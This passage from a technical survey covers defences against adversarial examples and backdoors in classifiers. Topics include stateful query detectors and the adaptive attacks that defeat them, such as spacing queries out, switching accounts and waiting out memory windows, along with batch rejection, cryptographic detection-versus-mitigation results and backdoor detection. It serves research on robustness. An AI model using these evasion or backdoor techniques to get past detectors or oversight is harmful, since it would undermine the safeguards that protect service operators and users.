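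Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible, but gives some evidence against it. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more training data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, standard robust training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the training images but does not do as well on new images, which suggests a shortage of data. C also uses its extra computing time only when answering, which is probably less useful than extra time for training.

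The experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. On ordinary ImageNet, a larger model that took over three times as much computing to train was slightly less accurate under attack than a smaller one (54.8% against 55.0%). Giving the smaller model a data set about ten times as large, with the same amount of training, raised its accuracy to 56.1%. But these experiments varied the computing used for training, so they are only indirect evidence about a classifier that searches at length before each answer.

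Some artificial tasks have robust classifiers, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast method can learn one. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a task, since people quickly recognise slightly altered pictures.

Detecting adversarial examples does not seem to require much more computation than classifying them correctly. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes how to turn a defence that classifies attacked inputs correctly into a detector, by flagging inputs where its answer differs from the original classifier's. This adds little computation. It is still unknown whether detection can require much less computation than correct classification.

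The assumption is weakest for certified defences. With unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed image, so it would not be surprising if a slow certified classifier beat the current record.

### Attacks and detectors outside the theorem

The proof also relies on two changes of size ε/2 adding up to a change of at most ε. Patches don't combine this way. If an attacker puts a patch in one corner of an image and C's search changes a patch in the opposite corner, the result differs from the original in two places. A detector guaranteed to catch any single patch may accept that image and mislabel it. C could then copy the wrong label even though the detector's guarantee held.

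A similar problem arises when an attacker can't undo a change. Suppose a malware author can add code to a program but can't remove any. C would have to search backwards from the altered program for one that the detector accepts, and it might find a program the attacker could never have made from the original. For a related theorem, Palumbo and colleagues require every allowed change to be reversible and the action space to consist of three rounds of some smaller change. Detection could be much easier than classification in action spaces that don't meet such conditions.

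The theorem also assumes that the detector applies a fixed rule to one input at a time. Palumbo and colleagues built another version of their defence that trains on the unlabelled inputs it is about to process, so its rule changes with the inputs. They were somewhat reassured that its 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was below the 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, but the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee that limit when the rule can change.

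Even where the theorem applies, an implausible claim may be true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested being suspicious of a mathematical proof if its method seems to prove something much stronger that the paper never mentions, and Tramèr compares the situation to this warning sign. Such a sign justifies a closer look, but only a successful attack shows that the detector fails.

Passing the check is weak evidence too. Two detectors passed in Tramèr's survey, and one of them, the noise-based detector with a claimed 66% on CIFAR-10, caught none of the attacks in the 2020 re-test.

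## Limiting sequences of queries

Tramèr's theorem covers detectors that judge each input separately. A stateful detector instead compares each input with earlier ones. This is useful against an attacker with black-box access because, without gradients, the attacker has to submit many slightly different versions of an image to learn which changes help. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran six such attacks on undefended classifiers, and the attacks needed an average of 6,721 queries per image. Some of these attacks use the probability that the classifier gives each class, and others use only its final answer.

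### Sequences as actions

The attacker's action is now a sequence of queries, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and the attacker can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) divides a stateful detector into parts. A feature extractor, h, turns each query into a short description that stays much the same when the image changes slightly. A query store holds the descriptions of past queries. The detector measures how far each new description is from those in the store. If the distance is too small, it rejects the query or bans the account.

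In the simplest version, with a minimum distance δ, a sequence gets through only if:

distance between h(xᵢ) and h(xⱼ) ≥ δ for every pair of queries in the sequence

A larger δ makes the detector stricter. A sequence of 100 queries contains 4,950 pairs, and a single pair that is too close triggers a response. An honest user who sends 100 unrelated photographs should have no such pair.

An attacker whose query is rejected gets no answer to it but can try another, while a banned attacker needs a new account to continue.

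### A search along a line

Suppose an attacker gradually blends a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Position 0 is the cat, position 64 is the dog, and the classifier's label changes to "dog" at position 21. The attacker wants the image labelled "dog" that is closest to the cat. The attacker halves the remaining gap with each query, trying positions 32, 16, 24, 20, 22 and 21, and finds that image in six queries.

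Suppose a detector rejects any query less than 8 away from an earlier one. The first three queries pass, but the detector rejects the next one, at position 20, because it is only 4 away from both 16 and 24. The attacker knows only that the answer changes somewhere between 16 and 24, and the best image so far is at 24.

The attacker can get further by also changing something unrelated in each image, such as the background, to keep the queries far enough apart. But these changes sometimes alter the classifier's answer. If each answer is right only 60% of the time, the attacker needs a majority vote of about 40 queries to be 90% sure of one step, or about 120 queries for the three remaining steps. The detector makes the search about 20 times longer but doesn't stop it, because an image made of thousands of numbers can be varied in more than enough ways to produce 120 well-spaced queries.

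### The first stateful detectors

OSD is Feng and colleagues' name for a 2020 detector from a team that included Carlini and Wagner. It stores each account's queries separately and describes images with a neural network trained to recognise similar ones. It bans an account when a query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours among that account's stored queries. An attacker can therefore send about 50 similar queries from one account and then switch to another.

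Blacklight, published in 2022, uses one store for queries from all accounts, so an attacker cannot avoid detection by switching accounts. It rounds the pixel values, divides the image into segments and converts each segment into a hash, a code that matches another only if the rounded segments are identical. It keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a query if about half of them match those of an earlier query. PIHA, a detector from 2023, also uses hashes but smooths the image first.

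When Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against Blacklight on three sets of images, none succeeded. PIHA stopped most of them, although one attack succeeded 39% of the time on pictures of faces. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query rarely helped the attacker, because changes large enough to hide the similarity between queries also disrupted the attack's search.

However, the standard attacks in these tests stopped at the first rejection. When the researchers let an attack called SurFree replace rejected queries and continue, its success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 79%. Li and colleagues later found that Blacklight flagged only 7% of SurFree's queries on those images, so an attacker who continues after a rejection loses few queries.

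### Rejections as information

A rejection also tells the attacker that two queries were too similar. Feng and colleagues used this idea in an adaptive method called OARS. It first uses acceptances and rejections to estimate how far apart queries need to be, then runs an existing attack with roughly that spacing. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the system uses. The table shows the results against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image.

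| Attack | What it uses | Standard success | Adaptive success | Average queries per adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square | Probabilities | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HSJA | Final answer | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | Final answer | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | Final answer | 0% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | Final answer | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |

Some attacks succeeded less often on larger images. Boundary, for example, succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. But for every detector that rejects queries, and every data set it was tested on, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

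The detectors made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 with Blacklight. Commercial services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the additional queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost in the study was about $18.

Simple repairs did not help much. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to make it stricter, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates between 63% and 95%. On text, Blacklight cut the success of a word-substitution attack from 100% to 0%, but a preliminary adaptive version of the attack brought it back to 78%, although it had to change a fifth of the words.

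### What wider spacing does to each side

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied how far a stricter threshold can help. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each query to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier query gave the same result. Honest queries lie close to whole numbers, each near a different one. A false positive occurs when an honest query strays so far that it rounds to the wrong number. The attacker takes an honest query and adds random changes that average zero and have standard deviation β. If a query consists of a single number and the false-positive rate is φ, then:

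detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − φ) × P(the change is larger than 0.5 in either direction)

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 95% when β is 0.25, 69% when β is 0.5, and 39% when β is 1. Allowing more false positives raises this limit, and spreading the queries out lowers it.

For images, which consist of many numbers, the researchers' formula sets the limit on detection in this model too high. It counts a query as escaping only if every number changes by more than 0.5, when one such change is enough.

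Hooda and colleagues saw the same pattern when they measured Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images. The more widely the attacker spaced the queries, the more false positives each detector produced at the same detection rate. But wider spacing also made the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate and less effective at increasing the classifier's error. A stateful detector works if any spacing wide enough to avoid detection is too wide for the attacker to estimate a useful gradient. The success of OARS shows that, against Blacklight and PIHA, some spacings avoided detection and still gave useful estimates.

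Their more general result also shows that the trade-off is worse when honest queries resemble each other. Li and colleagues tested this with videos of faces, treating each frame as a query. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of these harmless frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%. A service that analyses camera footage could hardly use either detector, let alone a stricter version.

### Judging the whole sequence

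Li and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by looking at how queries connect. Their detector, QPA, links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are very different. An attack tends to produce one large connected group, since each query builds on previous ones, while queries from honest users form small, scattered groups. QPA adds up the similarities of all the links in each group and flags groups with unusually high totals. A neural network then examines the shape of each flagged group to remove false alarms.

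Suppose an older detector rejects queries with a similarity above 0.5. If an attacker keeps every query at 0.4, the detector rejects none of them. With QPA, 30 such queries form a group whose 29 links total 11.6, while two honest images that happen to look alike total 0.4.

Across four image datasets, OARS attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. QPA flagged only 0.23% of the video frames. It did worst against attacks that needed few queries. Two attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 20% and 18% of the time because they sometimes needed fewer than ten queries, and QPA evaluates only groups of more than 15.

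The 4.08% comes from OARS, an attack designed for a different kind of detector. It keeps each query away from its nearest neighbour but isn't meant to keep groups small or change their shape. Li and colleagues also trained QPA's neural network on examples of the attacks they tested. They argue that larger steps between queries would make existing attacks fail more often, which is plausible, but they didn't build an attack aimed at the groups.

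*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a defence that tracks how the classifier's answers change over time. The probability of the original class tends to drift as an attack progresses, but it should vary without a pattern across similar pictures from a fixed camera. The defence first finds groups of similar queries, using partly random hashes that are harder for an attacker to predict. It then applies a standard statistical test for whether each probability in the series depends on earlier ones. The first stage can be strict because the second removes many of its false alarms.

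Lee and colleagues tested the new detector with sequences of 50 queries on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each classifier, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 100 sequences of camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences with one classifier and 96 with the other. In a separate test that mixed attacks into a stream of honest images, 6% of the queries that the new detector flagged for ImageNet were honest. Lee and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of flagged queries, so it isn't comparable with the rates above. A scene that changes gradually, such as a street at dusk, might make the probabilities drift and cause false alarms.

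The evidence on adaptive attacks is more limited. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of two attacks against the first stage only, using 20 images from each data set, and no attempt succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time. Lee and colleagues' attacks were therefore probably weaker than they could have been, and none of them tried to hide the drift in the probabilities.

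### Malware queries

Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack in malware detection. An attacker typically copies features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the classifier accepts it, so one query can differ substantially from the next. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, tested three earlier stateful defences on Android and Windows malware and found that attackers with no inside knowledge succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases.

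MalProtect combines several warning signs, including the distance between queries, how many features they share, and how unusual each file looks. A small model trained on simulated attacks uses these signs to predict whether an attack is under way. Against attackers who had the classifier's training data, MalProtect cut average success rates from peaks of 84–94% to 5–13%, depending on the data set. It typically detected an attack after two to seven queries. The most influential sign was how unusual the files looked, so some of the benefit may come from judging files individually.

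Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked and added and removed features to look more normal. This attacker did no better overall, and in some cases did worse as the share of removed features increased. As in the tests of RADAR, this suggests that the search missed some successful attacks. The test covered only Android apps, because Rashid and Such could not be sure that the Windows programs would still work if they removed features from the files.

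### When both sides learn

In most of these studies, the attacker adapts to a fixed detector. In *Adversarial Markov Games*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) let both attacker and defender learn by trial and error, with rewards for doing well. A Markov game is played over many turns, and each move affects the situation the players face next. Here the attacker submits a query, the defender answers, and chance decides whether the next query comes from the attacker or an honest user. The defender sees only the content of the queries, and the attacker sees only the answers.

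The defender answers suspicious queries with the second most likely class, because rejecting them would give the attacker information. It treats a query as suspicious if it is within a certain distance of the last query it judged to be an attack, and it learns how large to make that distance. The attacker learns what step sizes to use and, against the strongest defences, how much to rotate or otherwise disguise each query.

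The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for BAGS, an attack based on random search, and HSJA, which estimates gradients. An attack succeeded if, within 5,000 queries, it produced a chosen wrong label with an ℓ2 change of at most 3, a limit well above the usual one.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed distance | 0% | 7% |
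| Learning | Fixed distance | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning (best run for the attacker) | Learning | 5% | 23% |
| Learning (best run for the defender) | Learning | 0% | 1% |

The side that learns last usually gains, much as an attacker who knows a threshold gains by stopping just below it. But training helped the defender much more than choosing a distance by hand. The trained defence did less well on MNIST, where learning attackers beat it 39% of the time with BAGS and 36% with HSJA.

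A trained defence can also fail against an unfamiliar attack. When the CIFAR-10 defence first faced the OARS version of HSJA, half of the attacks succeeded. Retraining the defence against that attack cut this to 5%. A defender would therefore need to anticipate new attacks or notice them quickly. About half of the queries in these games came from the attacker, a far larger share than most services would see, which gave the defender more attacks to learn from.

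Answering with the wrong class also has a drawback. Feng and colleagues point out that if a system gives random answers to repeated queries, an attacker can get a wrong answer by sending the same unaltered image twice. An attacker who wants any wrong label, not a particular one, could exploit the second-most-likely-class rule in the same way. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested only attackers who wanted a particular label.

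### Accounts and query limits

A service can also limit how many queries each account may send, whatever they contain. The average successful SurFree attack against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 takes 145 queries, so with a limit of 100 a day it would take two days with one account or one day with two. The average NES attack would need 16 accounts to finish in a day. A lower limit slows attacks but also affects honest customers who send many images.

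The protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Feng and colleagues got past OSD's bans by running standard attacks from several accounts in turn. The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and used between 2 accounts (for Square) and 21 (for HSJA). If each account needed only an email address, the accounts would cost almost nothing. If each required an identity check and a $50 deposit, the attacker would lose between $100 and $1,050 per image, and might also fear prosecution. Banning accounts after fewer queries would raise the cost further, but OSD's designers found that this greatly increased false positives.

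Blacklight, QPA and MalProtect are built on the assumption that accounts are easy to get, so they compare queries across all accounts. Switching accounts therefore doesn't help an attacker, but one customer's images can cause the system to reject another's. For example, two people who photograph the same painting could trigger a false alarm, which keeping a separate store of queries for each account would avoid.

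### How long the store remembers

Because no service can keep every query in fast memory forever, Blacklight's designers proposed clearing the store once a day. They estimated that an attacker who paused after each rejection until the next reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack. QPA, which also resets daily, catches an attack after about 20 queries, so Li and colleagues similarly estimated that an average attack of 6,721 queries would take 333 days.

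The figures behind that average vary widely. SurFree needed 167 queries per image on CIFAR-10, and QPA took about 45 queries to detect it, so the same calculation gives about four days. An attacker with a particular target might well wait that long.

MalProtect keeps a sliding window of recent queries instead of clearing everything at once. Storing 10,000 queries takes only about 0.08 megabytes, but checking them all took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the window. At a service that receives a million queries a day, a window of 10,000 covers only about 14 minutes, so an attacker who sends one query every 15 minutes would never have two in the window at once. Rashid and Such leave such spaced-out attacks to future work, though they note that the attacker would have to know the size of the window.

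Other ways of saving memory have similar gaps. Lee and colleagues needed only about 25 megabytes for their ImageNet tests, partly because their detector drops groups that have not grown recently. QPA moves less suspicious groups from memory to disk, where they stay until the daily reset.

### Attacks that need only one query

An attacker can avoid the restriction almost entirely by preparing the image on a substitute model and then submitting it once. A single query gives the detector no pairs to compare, so a detector that checks only similarity accepts it unless it resembles someone else's query. Feng and colleagues left these attacks out of their study, reasoning that a service can combine a stateful detector with a separate defence against them.

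How easily an attacker can do this depends on the data and models they already have. Lee and colleagues note that the substitute's training data has to be similar to the target's, and that training a substitute for a complicated task takes a lot of resources. Some attackers who lack data send the target many queries and train the substitute on its answers. A stateful detector can make this harder. Hooda and colleagues cite SEAT, a 2021 detector that could force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. But if the attacker can train a good substitute on public data, or download a closely related model, the target receives no queries from them before the finished attack.

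Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on malware prepared with substitute models, and it classified more than 90% of all queries correctly. However, these examples made up at least 10% of the queries in every test, so the detector had many attacks to compare. The researchers generated the examples with methods not designed for malware, then undid any changes that might have stopped the programs from working, which weakened some of the attacks.

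## Attackers who may submit any input or have more computing power

An attacker with no limit on perturbation size, patch size or queries can submit any input, so the undetected set contains every input that the detector accepts. Tramèr's comparison of budgets ε and ε/2 then no longer applies. Some real attacks are close to this. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who get explicit images past filters with obvious changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture.

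Researchers have still proved some guarantees for this setting. Each depends on an assumption about what the defender sees before deciding, how complicated the task is, or how much computing power each side has.

### Waiting for the whole batch

Suppose a classifier is wrong on one input in a million, and the detector accepts that input. If the detector applies a fixed rule to each input separately, an attacker who finds this input can submit it 1,000 times and cause 1,000 mistakes. A defender who collects a batch of inputs before answering any of them could notice the copies.

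Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a game with three steps:

1. The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Chance draws n normal test inputs. The attacker, who knows the classifier, the training data and the learner's program, replaces as many of them as they like with any other inputs.
3. The learner examines the resulting batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to reject.

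For example, suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 100, and the correct label is "bad" inside some unknown interval and "good" outside it. The bad training examples run from 45 to 55, and the nearest good ones are at 35 and 65, so the interval must start between 35 and 45 and end between 55 and 65. If the learner rejects only inputs in those two gaps, it makes no mistakes whatever the attacker submits. It also rejects few normal inputs, since no training example fell in either gap.

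The problem is harder if the training data contains no bad examples. The interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring good examples, and rejecting all the gaps would mean rejecting almost everything. The learner can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than ten test inputs and label everything else "good". The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. If an attacker puts more than ten inputs in that gap, the learner rejects them all.

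### An algorithm for other tasks

The general algorithm, Rejectron, works with a chosen class of rules, such as all intervals. It looks for a second rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test batch. The training data can't show which rule is right, so Rejectron rejects every test input on which they disagree. It then repeats the search, counting only disagreements on the remaining inputs, until no such rule is left. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the original batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

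Rejectron finds the second rule by running an ordinary learning program on artificial data. This data contains the training examples with h's labels, each repeated n + 1 times, and the remaining test inputs with the opposite of h's labels. Because of the repetition, a mistake on one training example outweighs any gain from fitting the test inputs.

The proof bounds errors and false alarms separately. Suppose h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the batch. The correct rule agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on all of those inputs, so Rejectron would have found that rule, or another that disagrees with h at least as often, and continued. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and normal test inputs come from the same source, so it rarely rejects them either, provided the class of rules isn't too rich.

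The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because no interval can label three numbers in a row "bad, good, bad". With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted mistakes make up at most a share ε* of the batch, and Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of the original normal inputs, where:

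ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

The guarantee covers every batch that the attacker could submit, even with unlimited computing power. The table gives ε* for δ = 1%.

| VC dimension d | 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs | One million of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 54% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | 20% |

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better for every class. Halving the bound takes about four times as much data, both labelled and unlabelled, whereas twice as much labelled data would be enough without an attacker.

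### What the batch guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits mistakes as a share of the whole batch, so it may not protect against rare attacks. In the earlier example, 100 of the million inputs were attacks. Even for a task as simple as intervals, the theorem allows about 9,200 accepted mistakes in a batch of that size, so all 100 attacks could succeed. It also allows about 9,200 false alarms. Choosing a smaller ε lowers the limit on accepted mistakes but raises the limit on false alarms in proportion.

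The proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to the chosen class and stays the same between training and testing. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that its mistakes and false rejections will total much less than √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%, though the exact limit includes a constant factor. The learner also needs a program that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on any set of examples, which is generally impractical for neural networks.

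Some services can wait to check inputs in batches. An image host could check its uploads once a day and send the rejected ones to staff, although users might see a harmful image before the check. Goldwasser and colleagues used handwritten letters to test a variant that works without labels. In one test, the attacker found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them many times. In another, capital letters appeared in the test data but not in training. The method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or the attacker's copies.

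The second test shows that rejected inputs are not always attacks. A face classifier trained mainly on images of light-skinned people might reject many images of dark-skinned people for the same reason. The researchers advise against using their method in such cases.

### Detection against mitigation

Another line of work limits the attacker's computing power instead of the richness of the task. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence. In both, the defender trains and publishes a model f, and may keep some information private. The attacker studies f and sends an input.

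A defence by detection must flag the input if f gets it wrong. A defence by mitigation can use extra data or computation to produce a new answer, and must either answer correctly or flag the input. Both must rarely flag normal inputs.

Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, for classification, a detector exists whenever a mitigating defence does, and vice versa. To turn a detector into a mitigating defence, the defender returns f's answer together with the detector's flag. For the reverse, the defender flags any input on which the mitigating defence disagrees with f, as in the earlier conversion of a robust classifier into a detector. This works because each input has only one correct label. Neither conversion takes much computing power, unlike Tramèr's search for a nearby accepted input.

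This equivalence is limited because a mitigating defence can flag every attack without correcting any. The result therefore doesn't provide a fast version of Tramèr's conversion from a detector to a robust classifier.

### A defence, or an attack that works on everyone

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss released a heavily revised version in October 2026, with a new title and a different game. The defender now publishes a model f and a distinguishing rule R, and keeps secret only the string that supplies R's random choices. The attacker then sends an input. The defender answers with f and uses R to decide whether to flag the input, so the defender can't adjust f or R after seeing the attack.

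The size of an attacker or defender is the number of basic logic operations in its program, which roughly measures running time. The defender has an adversarial defence if f is accurate on normal inputs and every attacker up to a given size meets at least one of these conditions:

- f gets less than a share s of the attack inputs wrong.
- R's flag rate on attack inputs differs from its flag rate on normal inputs by at least c.

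The opposite of such a defence is a transferable attack, a single attack that works on every defender up to a given size. Each defender gets many of the attack inputs wrong, and none flags them at a noticeably different rate from normal inputs.

The main result for classification is a dichotomy. Every two-class task that a small enough program can learn has an adversarial defence or a transferable attack, provided the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' resources. (For technical reasons, the proof guarantees this winner for only about half of all input lengths.) If the learned model has an error rate of 1%, the two possible outcomes are:

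- An attack of size about S makes every defender of size about √S wrong at least 10% of the time, and changes their flag rates by less than one percentage point.
- A defence of size about S faces attackers of size about √S. Each attacker either fools the model less than 25% of the time or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

The second outcome is much weaker than what people usually expect from a detector. If R flags 1% of normal inputs, it only has to flag 1.005% of attacks. A defender would need millions of attack inputs to notice the difference, and nearly all of them would get through. The definition also allows R to flag attacks less often than normal inputs, and sets no limit on false alarms, unlike the April 2025 definition. These numbers are only the minimum the proof guarantees, and some tasks allow a far better defence.

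### An easy task and an impossible one

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give an example where a detector flags every successful attack, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The inputs are numbers, and the correct label changes from 0 to 1 at some unknown point. The defender keeps the training examples private and flags any number between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The model's mistakes all lie in this gap, so any successful attack must too. If the error and failure probabilities allowed in training are each 1%, the detector flags at most about 3% of normal inputs on average.

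In another of their examples, no efficient detector works. Each input contains a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The two bits match in normal inputs, so a classifier that reads the visible bit is always right on those inputs. Anyone can encrypt a bit with the public key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it.

The attacker encrypts one random bit and displays another. The two differ half the time, so the simple classifier is wrong half the time. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can label these inputs noticeably better than by guessing, or tell them from normal ones. A defender with enough computing power could break the encryption and label every input correctly.

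The researchers also show how to attach an encrypted bit to any two-class task without changing the labels of normal inputs. So even a task that is easy on normal inputs can leave an efficient defender unable to detect attacks.

### Where the square comes from

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove the dichotomy by imagining a table with a row for every attacker of size about √S and a column for every defender of that size. Each entry is the defender's score, which rises with the chance of labelling the attack input correctly and with the difference in flag rates. Both sides can choose their programs at random. A classic theorem of game theory then implies that the game has a value, which is a score the defender can guarantee and the attacker can stop the defender from exceeding.

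Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that each side can do nearly as well by choosing at random from about √S programs, ignoring logarithmic factors. If S is one million, each side chooses from about 1,000 programs of size 1,000, which have a total size of one million. The winning side therefore needs the square of its opponents' resources.

If the value is low, the attacker's random mixture is a transferable attack, and if it is high, the defender's mixture, B, provides the defence. The defender trains and publishes an ordinary classifier f, then tosses a private coin once. On heads, R flags an input if B does, and on tails, R flags it if B's label differs from f's. If B flags attacks at an unusual rate, the first check detects them. Otherwise B must label many of the attack inputs correctly, so either f does too or the second check detects the disagreement.

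*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares a researcher with the new one, included a watermark as a third possible outcome. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner recognise copies of the model. The new proof shows that the third outcome is unnecessary when the gap in resources is quadratic.

### Tasks with many correct answers

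The check for disagreement fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Two good translations of the same sentence may differ, so a difference between B and f doesn't show that either is wrong. The defender also has no general way to check whether an answer is valid.

To show that this can matter, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss constructed a task based on a long computation that nobody can shortcut. Each input has a level ℓ and contains a proof that somebody has completed ℓ steps. A valid answer must continue the computation by at least √ℓ steps, and can serve as the next input.

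An attacker can start at level 1 and keep feeding the model its own answers. If each answer advances exactly √ℓ steps from the current level ℓ, the attacker reaches level one million after about 2,000 answers. A model that the defender trained with only about a million steps of computation eventually fails. The attacker then encrypts the input that caused the failure, which hides its level. This input doesn't stand out because half of all normal inputs are also encrypted. Therefore, no published model and rule of that size form an adversarial defence.

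However, if the defender can compute after receiving an input, it needs only about 1,000 more steps to answer one at level one million. A special form of encryption lets the defender do this without decrypting the input. The researchers call this an active defence. Because it answers the attacker's inputs correctly, the task has no transferable attack either.

This example uses a resource gap somewhat smaller than quadratic. It is still unknown whether every generative task has a defence or a transferable attack at a quadratic gap, or whether some classification task has neither at a smaller gap.

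The April 2025 version had a similar task in which each level certified a number of training samples rather than a number of computing steps. The defender trained on K samples and could mitigate attacks with roughly √K fresh samples. No detector worked, even with far more samples. Gluch and Goldwasser presented this as a case where mitigation is possible and detection is not. The October version keeps a form of this example but distinguishes defences that fix their answers in advance from those that compute after the attack arrives.

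For classification, the defender gains no comparable advantage from computing after the attack arrives. The defender can include the same computation in the detection rule and flag any input where its result differs from the published model's output.

### When the attacker chooses the model

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a game in which the attacker alters the model and chance picks the input. The researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. Their game has four steps:

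1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of normal inputs and a clean model f.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of normal inputs.
4. The detector receives either f with a new normal input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

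The attacker has to commit to f before seeing the trigger. Suppose instead that the attacker saw the trigger first, and that each allowed model outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases the detector would receive a model that outputs 1 on one input, together with an unrelated random input, so no detector could do better than guessing at random.

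With the proper order, a detector with unlimited computing power wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is again the VC dimension. If d is 100 and the altered model differs on at most one input in 100,000, this probability is at least 98.5%. The detector uses the suspect model to label a small random sample, trains a new model on it, and repeats this many times. The samples usually miss the altered inputs, so most of the new models give the clean answer on the trigger. The detector rejects the input if the majority disagrees with the suspect model.

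Efficient detection isn't always possible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who may use any reasonably small program can scramble it so that no efficient detector flags the altered answer.

The table compares what each side controls in these games.

| Game | The attacker chooses | The defender fixes before the attack | Attacker's computing power | Limits false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
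| Batch with rejection (2020) | Any part of the test batch | The classifier | Unlimited | Yes |
| Detection or mitigation (April 2025) | The input | The published model | Limited | Yes |
| Adversarial defence (October 2026) | The input | The model, the rule and a private string | Limited | No |
| Backdoor (2024) | The clean and altered models | The detection method | Unlimited | Yes |

### A detector that is cheaper than learning

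A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues found a way to detect backdoors in decision trees with very little computation. The detector counts the tests on the path to the leaf and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the inputs are equally likely 40-bit strings, each question is about a different bit, and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. One input in 131,072 reaches any given leaf 17 questions deep. The detector therefore rejects at most 1,000/131,072, or 0.8%, of normal inputs if it rejects those that reach leaves at least that deep.

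Suppose the altered tree differs from the clean one on fewer than one input in 10 billion. The trigger is a random input, so there is at least a 99% chance that it reaches a leaf no more than 16 questions deep in the clean tree. If its leaf in the altered tree were also no deeper than 16, the two paths would fix at most 32 bits. At least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, would then follow both paths. The trees disagree on all those inputs, which is more than the rules allow. The trigger's leaf in the altered tree must therefore be at least 17 questions deep, so the detector rejects the trigger.

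The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no example data. Learning the tree again would require many examples, so detection takes fewer resources than learning here. The researchers don't yet have a natural class of models that is efficient to defend but not to learn.

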